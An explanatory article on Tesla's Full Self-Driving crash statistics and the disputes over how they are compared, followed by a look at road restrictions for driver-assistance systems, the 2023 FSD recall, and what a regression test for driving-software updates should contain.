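Fleet-wide crash rates cover far more driving than any test. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports Tesla's North American figure of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla generally counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar device.

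Tesla's leaders have used such figures to argue that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. A Reuters investigation concluded in May 2026 that the company was exaggerating, and in June two US senators asked NHTSA to examine the claims. NHTSA said it was reviewing their letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026).

The critics mainly object that Tesla compares different kinds of crash. It counts airbag crashes in its own cars but uses a US average based on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are less severe. The average American vehicle is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety features. The senators add in their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), that Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the five seconds before it, compared with 30 seconds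 in NHTSA's reporting order. If a driver took over from a bad manoeuvre and crashed six seconds later, Tesla would not count the crash.

Tesla replies that its main evidence is a different comparison, between Teslas running FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves. It calls this the most direct comparison because both figures come from the same fleet and data system. Tesla says it chose the towing data for the US average because the other large federal crash sample consists mostly of crashes with only property damage. It accepts that its assumptions could make the US average too high or too low. The senators say that federal data on airbag crashes would have allowed a closer match.

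The choice of comparison greatly affects how large a safety advantage appears. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Koopman calculates from Tesla's November 2025 figures that FSD on highways has a 1.8-fold advantage over manually driven Teslas with modern safety features, and a 5.9-fold advantage over Tesla's US average.

Comparing Teslas with Teslas is fairer, but drivers still choose when to use FSD. They may switch it on for easy stretches and drive the hard ones themselves. In 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of miles in manually driven Teslas, and highways have fewer crashes per mile. Across all roads, the major-collision rate in Tesla's European evidence is 61% lower with FSD. If FSD had the same mix of roads as manual driving, it would be 48% lower.

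That is still a large difference, and reasonable evidence that drivers using FSD on the roads they choose have fewer major crashes per mile. But Tesla did not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day, or how often drivers meet unprotected turns and merges, so the comparison doesn't prove that FSD causes the difference. The crash rate also measures the car and driver together, so if a driver prevents a crash by correcting the car at every exit, the car's errors there will not appear in the statistics.

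The average crash rate can also change with the mix of roads driven, even if the software stays the same. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post strongly critical of Tesla, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At Tesla's 2025 crash rates, that change alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%.

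The main weakness of using an average crash rate for a release decision is that it can hide one dangerous layout. The European evidence lists 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles with FSD in North America. Suppose drivers meet a certain kind of left-hand exit once every 10,000 miles, and one pass in 10,000 ends in a major collision. Those exits would account for 19 crashes in 1.9 billion miles, or 5% of the total. The statistical uncertainty in the total is about 10%, so nobody could detect the problem from the average. A maker therefore needs a separate limit for each layout as well as an overall crash rate.

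### Restricting the system to suitable roads

A maker that finds a dangerous layout can restrict where the system works. In 2017, after the Williston truck crash, the NTSB recommended that makers limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five carmakers told the NTSB what they were doing about the recommendation. Tesla did not formally respond, but told investigators that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive, and that the driver decides where to use it.

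The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify such limits. NHTSA said it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a pattern of defects. The NTSB concluded that checking makers' safeguards after the Williston crash might have prevented the fatal crash in Delray Beach. In 2024, NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use so widely.

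Tesla's argument has some force. Drivers can see roadworks, snow or an unusual junction that a map does not show, and strict limits on where a system operates may make it unavailable on quiet rural roads where it is useful. But the argument depends on drivers knowing what the system cannot do and paying attention, and the crashes in Williston, Delray Beach and Key Largo show that some do neither. All three happened on roads where the system would have been unavailable if it had been restricted to motorways.

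Ford and General Motors restrict hands-free driving to mapped roads, which shows that such limits are practical. Their safety benefit is harder to show. Koopman cites General Motors' claim that Super Cruise has covered 700 million hands-free miles without an at-fault crash, but Tesla's statistics count crashes regardless of fault, so the two records are not comparable. Ford's limits did not prevent the deaths in San Antonio and Philadelphia, where the drivers were inattentive on roads that the system allowed. The limits also do not apply to Ford's hands-on lane centring.

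A system restricted to motorways still has to handle splits and ramps. In 2018, AAA tested Level 2 systems in a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo. In those tests, which the NTSB cites, most of the systems could not stay in their lane on curved motorway sections, including where one motorway leads to another. The Mountain View crash also happened on a motorway.

Restrictions also create problems. The driver has to take over at each boundary, perhaps just before a difficult junction, so the car needs to give early warning. At 30 metres per second, ten seconds' warning has to start 300 metres before the boundary. If the map is out of date, the car may not detect that it has reached a restricted place. If the system switches off too often, drivers may stop using it or lose track of whether it is steering.

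There is a strong case for restricting a highway system to motorways, because drivers lose only uses the maker did not design it for. The same limit would rule out most of a city system's intended uses, so it makes more sense to exclude particular layouts, such as level crossings, until the maker has enough evidence that the car can handle them.

### The 2023 recall

A maker can also fix the software, but then it has to show that the fix works. On 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about FSD Beta and asked for a recall. Tesla filed one on 15 February. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), it covered 362,758 cars and four behaviours that could break traffic laws or customs:

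- driving through certain junctions on a yellow light that had been showing for some time;
- not stopping for long enough at certain stop signs;
- not adjusting speed properly where the speed limit changes;
- changing lanes out of certain turn-only lanes to continue straight on.

Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and described the recall as voluntary, "out of an abundance of caution". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, and knew of no injuries or deaths. The remedy was a free over-the-air software update.

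The report does not identify what caused the behaviours. According to the report, the update will "improve" how the car handles them, but it includes no measure of improvement or target. An outsider could therefore confirm that a car had received the update, but could not tell from the report whether the fault was gone.

In 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 after drivers reported similar errors, including going straight from turn-only lanes. These reports don't establish that the recall failed. Tesla had rebuilt FSD around a single neural network between the recall and the investigation, so the update may have worked on the old software and the error may have returned with the new one. The errors may also differ. The recall describes a car changing lanes to leave a turn-only lane, while several of the 2025 reports describe a car that stayed in the lane and drove straight across the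 junction.

We also can't tell from the number of reports whether the update worked. The 2025 investigation covers about 2.9 million cars, eight times as many as the recall did. Even if the update had cut the failure rate per car by 80%, eight times as many cars would still produce 60% more failures.

To find out what happened, a tester would need a version of the software from before the recall, the version with the update, and a version from 2025. Only Tesla is likely to have all three. If the updated version passes the turn-only tests and the 2025 version fails them, the fix worked and a later change undid it. If both fail, the fix was incomplete from the start.

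### What a regression test should contain

A regression test checks that an update has not brought back an old fault or created a new one. For a turn-only lane, the set should include:

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The reported failure, on both the old and the new software | Whether the fix works where the fault appeared |
| The same junction at other speeds, in other light and in heavier traffic | A fix that works only in the reported conditions |
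| Turn-only lanes at junctions that engineers did not use for the fix | A fix that works only at known places |
| Lanes from which cars may either turn or go straight | Overcorrection, such as leaving a lane that permits the planned route |
| Failures from earlier recalls and investigations | Old faults that have returned |
| Ordinary driving | New problems elsewhere, such as needless braking |

The old software has to fail the first test at least sometimes. If it always passes, the test does not reproduce the fault, and a pass by the new software is not evidence of a fix. The number of clean runs the new software needs depends on how often the old version failed. If the old version failed one time in ten, 29 clean runs are enough to show an improvement at 95% confidence, but it takes about 3,000 if the old version failed one time in 1,000.

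Engineers should keep some of the test junctions out of training and debugging. Otherwise, the software may learn those junctions without learning the general rule. If the system is a single network, the maker should run the whole test set after every update, because retraining the network to obey turn arrows can change how it behaves at roundabouts or exits. In a modular system, engineers can sometimes test only the part they changed and the parts that depend on it.

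Patching a single junction, as Tesla may have done in Joppa, is the weakest kind of fix, because the same fault can remain at others. A tester can check for this by testing similar junctions chosen at random. If the tester tries 149 and none shows the fault, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such junctions have it. This works only if the tester makes enough runs at each junction to expose the fault where it exists.

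After these tests, the maker can send the update to a small share of its customers first. If 3,000 cars each pass ten highway splits a day, they make 30,000 passes daily, although many will be at the same splits. The maker must count drivers' corrections as possible failures and review the video of each one, because if it waits for crashes, it will find the problem too late.
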